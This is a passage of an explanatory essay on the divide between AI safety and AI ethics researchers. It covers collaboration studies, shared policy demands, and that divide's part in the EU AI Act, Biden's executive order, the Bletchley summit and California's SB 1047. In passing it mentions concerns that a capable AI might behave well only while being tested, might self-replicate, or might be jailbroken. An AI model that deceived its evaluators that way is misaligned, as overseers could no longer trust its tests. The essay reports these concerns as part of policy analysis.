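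The US state reports show almost no sign that concern about extinction distracted the committees from present harms. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61 percent of the reports mentioned discrimination and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appeared in 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison. Only about one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Concentrated power and environmental damage, two standard concerns of AI ethics, were mentioned no more often. The committees wrote much more about benefits than about risks, and economic growth was one of the aims for 11 of the 18.

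US senators showed similar enthusiasm. Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, where the largest group of witnesses came from technology companies. Senators repeated promises about curing cancer and slowing climate change, often leaving out the companies' own qualifications. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the hearings did cover present harms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

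Both studies suggest that the promised benefits of AI take attention away from present harms and from the risk of extinction. But eighteen reports and six hearings are a small sample, and neither study tracked attention before and after the warnings of 2023. Researchers could do this with the data behind *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), from a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws and other documents on how fully each covers 24 kinds of risk.

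### Four demands and the premises they need

People who disagree about AI can still support the same demand if it depends only on premises they share, or if they reach it from different premises.

| Demand | What a supporter has to believe | What a supporter can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI can do serious harm, companies won't check enough by themselves, and tests can find the problem in time. | AI will exceed human intelligence. |
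| Company liability | Victims can trace harm to a company, and the threat of paying will make it more careful. | Future AI will be much more capable than today's. |
| Limits on data centers | Data centers harm the environment or their neighbors, or they speed up dangerous AI. | AI works well. |
| A ban on superintelligence | Trying to build it does harm or risks disaster, and governments can stop people from trying. | Anyone is close to succeeding. |

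**Testing before release** is the easiest to agree on. An AI ethics scholar might test whether a hiring program rejects more women, while an AI safety researcher might test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and a regulator can require both tests. The two groups would argue over the testing budget, and both have reasons not to rely on tests alone. Gebru and Torres doubt that anyone can properly test a system that has no defined purpose, while AI safety researchers fear that a capable system might behave well only while it's being tested. Some critics also expect companies to shape the tests to suit themselves.

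Company liability fits the AI ethics view best, because it treats harm as something a company did. It works less well against catastrophe, since no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth of that. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. AI safety advocates can still support liability for smaller accidents and hope it makes companies more careful in general, but they will want other rules too.

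Limits on data centers attract people with opposite views of AI's abilities. Those who think AI is mostly useless object to wasting water and electricity on it. Others think AI is becoming too powerful, and they see limits as a way to control it. Companies need huge computing sites to train AI, and governments can find and restrict those sites. McKibben could support limits for climate reasons alone.

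This agreement may not hold once the groups discuss specifics. A data center with clean power and plenty of water would satisfy many environmental campaigners, but developers could still use it to train a dangerous model. Moving it to another state would satisfy only the neighbors. Unions whose members build data centers may oppose any limits.

**A ban on superintelligence** could draw support from people who disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban its development and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules. Yudkowsky's fear of extinction leads directly to such a ban. McKibben could support it because he values human life as it is. Scholars who share Mitchell's objection to general AI as a goal could support it without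 predicting that anyone will succeed, since the attempt already uses money and energy and gives a few companies more power.

Bender and Hanna would have more trouble supporting the bill's ban on superintelligence. They see superintelligence as a sales pitch, so to them Congress would be endorsing criti-hype, criticism that accepts the industry's inflated claims. A transhumanist who accepts Bostrom's definition of existential risk would object for the opposite reason, because a truly permanent ban could rule out the posthuman future. That person could support the bill's temporary pause but oppose its permanent ban.

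## Do the two research communities work together?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Two large studies of published papers found that they rarely write together or discuss each other's arguments. The second study also found very little open hostility, which suggests that the 2023 quarrel took place mostly in open letters, interviews and social media. Campaigners can cooperate even when researchers don't, because signing a joint demand takes a few minutes, while writing a joint paper takes months and usually requires a shared method.

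### Who writes with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration between the two fields. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety, including FAccT and AIES. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as safety, and one that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics. The remaining 9.5 percent matched both and counted as mixed. They classified each author by adding up the matches in that author's papers.

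Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorships joined two people from the same camp. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If two camps of similar size mixed at random, it would be about 50 percent.

The rate was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall rate because a collaboration between the camps counts against both camps' rates but only once in the overall rate. Together, the three figures imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each.

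This allows only two groups, yet 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers had matched terms from both lists. The calculation must have left these authors out or assigned them to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent covers only specialists and omits the people most likely to connect the fields. The keywords are also crude. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics researcher could count as mixed just for describing how a study worked.

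Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared in 88.1 percent of those chains. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the links to 5 percent of papers, but in the results they measured authors.

Any co-authorship network has a few people with many co-authors, so some concentration is normal. To allow for this, Roytburg and Miller built two kinds of random network. For one, they kept the real co-authorship links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels. For the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomly changed who those co-authors were.

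| Share of chains through the best-connected authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Shuffled co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The real network is more concentrated than the random ones, but shuffling the labels changes the figures by only 2 to 5 points. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network rather than from the divide between the fields. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields extremely fragile because the top 1 percent's share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same thing happens in both random networks.

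Their other removal test is more convincing. Without the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rises to 90.7 percent, so collaborations between the camps fall from about 17 in 100 to about 9. Prolific researchers do seem to account for much of the contact between the fields.

Safety and ethics researchers were also farther apart than chance would predict. In 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, the two researchers could reach each other in five or fewer steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs within safety but 15.0 percent for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. AI ethics may be more a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

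Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints (papers posted before peer review). Safety researchers release much of their work as preprints, so the study misses some of the field's latest research. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether people read and learn from work they didn't help write.

### What they write about each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the contents of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the researchers gathered 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual authors.

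They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Each score counts as either high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2), which gives four modes. The model scored all but 19 papers, whose full text was unavailable.

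| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: researchers ignore the other field or mention it in passing | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: they include its concerns but avoid the disagreements | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: they face the disagreements and look for joint work | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
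| Radical confrontation: they try to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A mathematician has no obvious reason to discuss racial bias in a proof about noisy data, nor does a sociologist to discuss rogue AI in a study based on interviews with data labelers. The figure probably reflects specialization at least as much as avoidance. A comparison with two neighboring fields that get along would help separate specialization from avoidance, but neither study includes one.

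Only 32 papers in more than seven years were openly hostile, and 26 of them came from ethics. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. One argument in the confrontational ethics papers is that fears of losing control are based on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall under coexistence or bridging. They were also more likely to mention the other field, though 60 percent never did, compared with 75 percent of ethics papers. The signatures of 2023 showed the same imbalance. Most mentions of the other field were superficial.

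The scoring is less reliable than the exact counts suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they were persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores are no longer an independent check on the model.

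Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 1 percent of that group, it would have missed about 34 papers, more than half the number of bridging papers it found. A sample of 100 could easily contain none of them. Such an error would barely change the overall picture, but it could change the comparison between the fields.

The choice of venues also blurs that comparison. All AIES papers counted as ethics, including those on controlling advanced AI.

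### Where their research overlaps

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found many problems that both fields study. For example, both want to explain how AI systems reach decisions. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may examine a model's internal workings to monitor or control what it does. Both fields also work on poor benchmarks, undocumented training data, malicious use and weak governance. When a system receives data unlike its training data, safety researchers worry that it will perform badly and ethics researchers that it will treat people unfairly.

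Researchers in the two fields engage with each other most directly over human values, both cooperating and disagreeing. About 31 percent of the bridging papers and the same share of the confronting papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. Researchers who bridge the fields typically apply a safety technique, such as training a model on human feedback, to an ethics question, such as whose values the model should follow. Their opponents doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

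By contrast, none of the 91 bridging or confronting papers dealt with making models robust to attacks and unusual inputs, while 20 percent of the disengaged papers did. This is a missed opportunity, because protections can interfere with one another. For instance, some methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalized groups. Safety and ethics researchers could study such conflicts together and find out whom they harm.

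A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sorted the arguments in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. About three quarters of the papers from each field dealt with whether tests of AI systems show what people claim they show. Researchers from both fields might therefore agree that today's tests aren't good enough, which matters for the demand for testing before release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this sorting against independent human judgment, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of the four modes.

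There are some signs that the fields are moving closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists year by year. The two collections grew more alike, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform, although that wouldn't easily explain why safety papers changed more. Safety papers may also have changed because safety researchers now study the same chatbots as ethics researchers, whereas many once studied programs learning to play games. Papers can grow more alike without the two groups working together. Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration across all years combined, so their results can't show whether it has increased.

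### An attempt at a shared institution

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published appeals to bridge the two communities, but no organization was behind them. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit based in Paris, has tried to fill that role since 2024. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted about the pause letter.

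The association held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* names Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had signed the extinction statement, and Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, among those who spoke with urgency. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

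More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, held at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Marc Rotenberg, the privacy campaigner who had signed the pause letter, spoke on a panel about human values and social norms. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

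Much of the association's known funding comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.85 million in general support in a grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another $1.95 million in a second notice under the same title (2026). An ethics scholar who distrusted the pause letter because of its backers has the same reason to distrust the association, though the money doesn't prove that the institute controls the program.

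Roytburg and Miller, whose paper appeared in the association's proceedings in July 2026, praise it as a first step. But they point out that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose benchmarks that test two things at once, such as fairness across groups and resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules).

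### What researchers say about working together

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the association's 2026 conference. They grouped respondents by type of work rather than by camp. The technical group, which works on topics such as alignment and model evaluation, is closest to AI safety. The sociotechnical group, which includes psychologists and people who study fairness, is closest to AI ethics. The other two groups work on governance and on philosophy.

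Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. This agrees with Roytburg and Miller's finding that safety researchers mostly write with one another, though it suggests that technical researchers bear more of the responsibility than the co-authorship figures indicate. Even so, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area.

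Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills, the decline of smaller languages, biased decisions in courts and hiring, and human extinction. The groups largely agreed on how serious these were and rated biased decisions and extinction as the most serious. This agreement is striking given how bitterly people have argued over extinction, but the sample probably explains part of it. Someone who thinks extinction risk is a scam is unlikely to attend a conference on safe and ethical AI. Only seven respondents worked in industry, and more than 90 percent worked in North America or Europe.

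The groups differed more over evidence. Sociotechnical researchers had a stronger preference than technical researchers for studies with human participants over methods such as automated benchmarks. Several interviewees thought existing experiments with people were badly designed. Other doubts came from unfamiliarity, such as one technical researcher's suspicion that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

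Researchers also faced practical obstacles. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had lost the funding for a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and building general AI planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Students in that position can't easily start a joint project, whatever they think of the other field.

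Interviewees valued the association's conference but thought it still leaned toward safety, whose groups "have money and presence", as one governance researcher put it. Another interviewee found the attempts to bridge the two communities superficial, said they "didn't quite work this year", and wanted social scientists to approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. Bo and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a technical study to make it look rigorous.

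## What did the split mean for the first AI laws?

Between 2021 and 2024, AI safety and AI ethics groups lobbied separately for the first rules on advanced AI, and sometimes argued in public about whose concerns deserved attention. The split probably did them little harm on the European Union's AI Act or President Biden's executive order on AI, since groups can ask for the same rules without working together. Industry lobbying weakened the Act, and President Trump revoked the order after winning the 2024 election. The split mattered more at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where time and seats were limited. It also gave opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, a useful argument, though nobody has shown that this argument decided the outcome.

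### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their intended use. A few uses would be illegal, "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing would have to meet strict rules, and most others would face few or none. This left a gap for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which companies can adapt to many tasks. The Mozilla Foundation pointed out that the draft effectively exempted the developers of these models from several requirements. A small firm that used GPT-3 to screen job applicants would have had to meet the rules for a model it hadn't built and couldn't inspect.

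The Future of Life Institute began lobbying on the EU's AI Act early. Its first set of proposals, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), included sections on whistleblowers and a right of complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body with interests closer to AI ethics, asked for a right of complaint at about the same time, according to EU Reporter's *'Globally significant' AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* (2022). The final law lets people complain to a national authority and protects whistleblowers.

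The Future of Life Institute proposed wording for new articles of the AI Act in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). Developers of general-purpose AI would have to look for foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database, and pass an outside assessment before selling them. The paper doesn't mention extinction. Its examples are anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide. It also argues that small European companies shouldn't be responsible for flaws in American models. The proposed rules would have applied to biased models whatever the institute's motives were, though a suspicious reader could call the paper's approach the tactic that Baum had recommended.

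In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the AI Now Institute published a brief by AI ethics scholars, with Gebru, Hanna and Myers West among its lead authors. More than 50 people and organizations joined them in arguing that general-purpose models carry risks that nobody can fix at the point of use, so the law had to cover developers' data and design choices. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute were asking the EU for much the same thing that spring, even as she attacked the institute's pause letter.

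| Question | Future of Life Institute | AI Now brief | Google and Microsoft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models should the rules cover? | All general-purpose AI, under a definition that combined the wording of the EU's member governments and the Parliament | All general-purpose AI, with the member governments' definition as a model | Only the most capable models | Basic duties for nearly all, and extra duties for the most capable |
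| Who should be responsible? | Mainly the original developer | The developer, throughout the product's life | Companies that put a model to a high-risk use | Developers have duties for the model, and companies have others for high-risk uses |
| Can a developer escape by forbidding risky uses? | No | No | Both wanted the rules to follow the use | No, for the duties on general-purpose models |
| Who should check? | Outside assessors | Researchers and civil society should help choose the methods | Microsoft wanted no reference to independent experts | Developers test their own models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |

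The two groups emphasized different things, but a legislator could have accepted both of their proposals. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue*, the Future of Life Institute's position paper for the final negotiations, warned about chemical, biological and cyber weapons as well as discrimination. They wanted developers to check who their customers were and how those customers used a model, which Microsoft and OpenAI already favored in some form. AI Now, in its brief, warned regulators against endorsing narrow tests that could turn into a box-ticking exercise.

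#### What the companies asked for

OpenAI sent staff to meet Commission officials in June 2022 and followed up in September with a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company used the paper to argue that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have made some text and image generators high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The version of the law that the European Parliament passed in June 2023 didn't include that amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. OpenAI wasn't the only opponent, however, so Perrigo's documents can't show how much the company's lobbying contributed to the outcome.

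In March 2023 the two lawmakers leading the Parliament's work proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of the Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Parliament then dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI and wrote lighter duties for "foundation models", the large models that other companies build products on.

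| Recorded meetings about AI in 2023, up to the autumn | Total | With industry | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior European Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 87% |

Civil society groups had 12 of the 97 Commission meetings, and academics and research institutes had one. Google alone had ten. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took the numbers from official registers and explained how it sorted them. The count shows how unequal access was, but it can't measure influence, because officials may meet a company often and still ignore it. A joint campaign by AI safety and AI ethics groups would still have had far fewer meetings than the companies.

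The companies also had more staff to work on the details. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, set out in columns like the negotiators' working text. Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and both resisted having to report on environmental impact.

#### France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with outside audits for the most capable models. Talks broke down on November 10, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" with no penalties at first, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story. Developers would have published "model cards" describing what each model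 could and couldn't do. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

The three governments were concerned about their own AI companies. Fortune (2023) linked the reversal to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed it to pressure from domestic AI companies. France had similar hopes for Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, had helped start a letter against the foundation model rules that June. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives signed it, including the heads of Renault and Siemens. They warned of a "critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic".

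On November 26, AI experts who supported the rules published a letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy that opposed letting companies regulate themselves, Euronews (2023) reported. The next day, technology trade associations attacked the proposed rules in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023).

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires all developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. *Article 51* (European Commission) creates a second category for models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic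 operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires developers of these models to do adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The law's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights as well as public health and security, so it can cover both groups' concerns.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. Developers can show they are complying by following a code of practice, but they have legal duties whether or not they sign one, and the Commission can fine them. AI safety and AI ethics groups secured the principle that developers are responsible, but not the independent assessment that the Future of Life Institute had wanted.

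AI ethics groups suffered a bigger loss over high-risk systems. The negotiators let companies decide for themselves, under certain conditions, that a system on the high-risk list wasn't actually risky. Over a hundred civil society organizations objected, and so did the Parliament's lawyers. Companies had been demanding this loophole for years, and AI safety groups weren't responsible for it.

Corporate Europe Observatory also thought that talk of existential risk had helped the companies by getting their executives meetings with senior politicians and distracting from present harms. The strongest support for this is a position paper from October 2023 in which Microsoft asked for rules on "only the most capable category of models". If lawmakers worry mainly about future superhuman systems, a company can offer to accept strict rules for those and ask lawmakers not to regulate anything else.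 But Brakel and Uuk, Europe's most active AI safety lobbyists, were arguing against Microsoft's position, because they had asked for rules on all general-purpose AI.

### President Biden's executive order

The United States had no comparable law. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* was only advice, and civil rights groups wanted President Biden to make it binding on federal agencies. AI safety groups wanted the government to know who was training the largest models. The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on October 30, 2023, gave something to both. Its opening lists discrimination, bias, the displacement of workers and risks to national security in a single sentence.

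The safety provisions put direct duties on companies. The president's order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a powerful "dual-use" model, one with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote testing guidelines, the reports also had to include any tests the company had done on biological weapons, software attacks, and "the possibility for self-replication", a capability Joy had feared in machines in 2000.

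The order used computing power to decide who had to report:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model limit of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. The government would therefore have known about machines that could train a reportable model before anyone trained one. The model limit was ten times the EU's, so it covered fewer models.

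The civil rights provisions mostly instructed federal agencies. They directed the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement against discrimination by automated systems, and called for guidance on tenant screening and public benefits. This difference arose because a president can only use powers granted by the Constitution or Congress, not because AI safety had won out over AI ethics. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies for national defense, but no similar law lets a president write new discrimination rules for landlords. The civil rights provisions did have practical effects. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if it failed minimum standards.

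The two groups helped each other with the first AI laws, or at least didn't obstruct each other. Transformer's 2024 article *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* says both communities supported the order and the EU AI Act. Its author belongs to the AI safety community and was arguing for unity, but the text of the order supports the claim, since neither group had to give up a section for the other to get one.

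President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda for revocation, beginning with one on racial equity, and gives no separate reason for revoking the AI order. A second order that month required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The civil rights provisions may have made the order a more attractive target, but business groups had also attacked its reporting requirements. Better relations between AI ethics and AI safety could not have changed the result of the election, and only Congress could have made the order's rules permanent.

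### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government chose to focus on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and on the dangers of people misusing them or losing control of them. AI safety groups had wanted governments to address both dangers.

More than a hundred organizations and individuals protested the summit in an open letter to Sunak on October 30. The Trades Union Congress, the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group and the nonprofit Connected by Data organized the letter, and Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO were among the signatories. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and a "closed door event", and said Sunak had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving seats to the companies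 that build it. They wanted him to discuss people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are profiled by lenders based on their postcode.

The exclusion was only partial, since the published list of participants included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. But it included no trade union, which is hard to defend at a meeting about a technology whose makers expected it to transform work.

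The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting declaration. It warned of possible "catastrophic" harm and also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. None of this was binding. In a speech in London during the summit, U.S. Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a wider meaning of safety. If an elderly man lost his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, wasn't that existential for him?

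Of the four cases, Bletchley best supports the view that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms. A two-day summit has a fixed number of hours and seats, whereas legislators can add another article to a law. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim about executives' access also fits the summit better than the EU negotiations.

Sunak decided whom to invite to the summit, and he had said the week before that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Most AI safety groups there wanted binding rules, as the protesters did, but the summit placed no new legal duties on the AI companies that attended. If the two groups had jointly demanded a bill, they might have embarrassed him, but his government had already decided not to regulate quickly.

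### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were already a small coalition of three organizations: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. A developer would have had to:

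- write and follow a safety plan;
- keep the ability to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. It let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. It also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so that researchers wouldn't depend on large companies.

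SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill, as did the National Organization for Women and more than a hundred film and television professionals. The service workers' union SEIU also supported it. Nothing in the bill protected acting jobs, but the actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers, so they already distrusted companies that promised to use AI responsibly. They got their own laws in September 2024, when Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas.

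AI ethics groups were much less visible. None of the best-known ones sponsored SB 1047, and few campaigned for it. Mozilla, whose foundation had helped write the brief on the EU AI Act, worried that SB 1047 would harm open-source developers. Many AI ethics advocates cared more about AB 2930, a California bill against discrimination by automated decision systems.

Meta, Google, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 or raised serious objections. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate advanced AI, and that state rules could slow progress and drive companies out of California. In August, Wiener accepted amendments that dropped a planned state agency and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably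 outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, separately opposed it.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, made the distraction argument in a letter to Wiener. She complained that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. AI ethics scholars had been making this argument since 2016, and an opponent of regulation could now use it against an AI safety bill. Lofgren may have been sincere, but defeating the bill addressed none of the harms she listed.

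The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. An AI ethics scholar could have raised both objections. But Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had worried publicly about driving the industry away.

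The groups both helped and hindered each other. Unions and a youth group with roots in criminal justice gave the bill support that AI safety organizations could not have provided alone. But the distraction argument gave Democrats a respectable reason to oppose it. Support from AI ethics groups might have weakened Lofgren's letter, but it is much less clear that it would have changed Newsom's decision, since he had already disregarded the actors' union and large majorities in the legislature.

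### Did infighting help the industry?

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2024) wrote that "doomers" and "ethicists" were helping to "clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other. They pointed out that dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress, and that a series of Senate forums had led to few firm proposals beyond more spending on AI. Both worked at a Georgetown University research center, and Toner had also served on OpenAI's board.

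They suggested policies that each group could support for its own reasons:

- more money and expertise for regulators;
- better ways of measuring what AI systems do;
- independent audits;
- a public register of AI incidents;
- disclosure by developers;
- clear liability for harm.

This is a sensible list, and the groups had already asked for much of it. But Arnold and Toner named no bill that failed because the two groups disagreed about it. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though extinction was not an issue in that debate.

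Transformer blamed the companies more directly. It noted that Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI, IBM had about ten, and the investor Marc Andreessen was spending millions on his own political agenda. It also suggested that companies were encouraging the quarrel. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had said people should worry about current problems instead of "speculative future risks". His remark is weak evidence that companies were trying to divide their critics, since he may have thought the future risks unlikely. But it shows that a company could use AI ethics arguments against AI safety without accepting the demands of AI ethics scholars.

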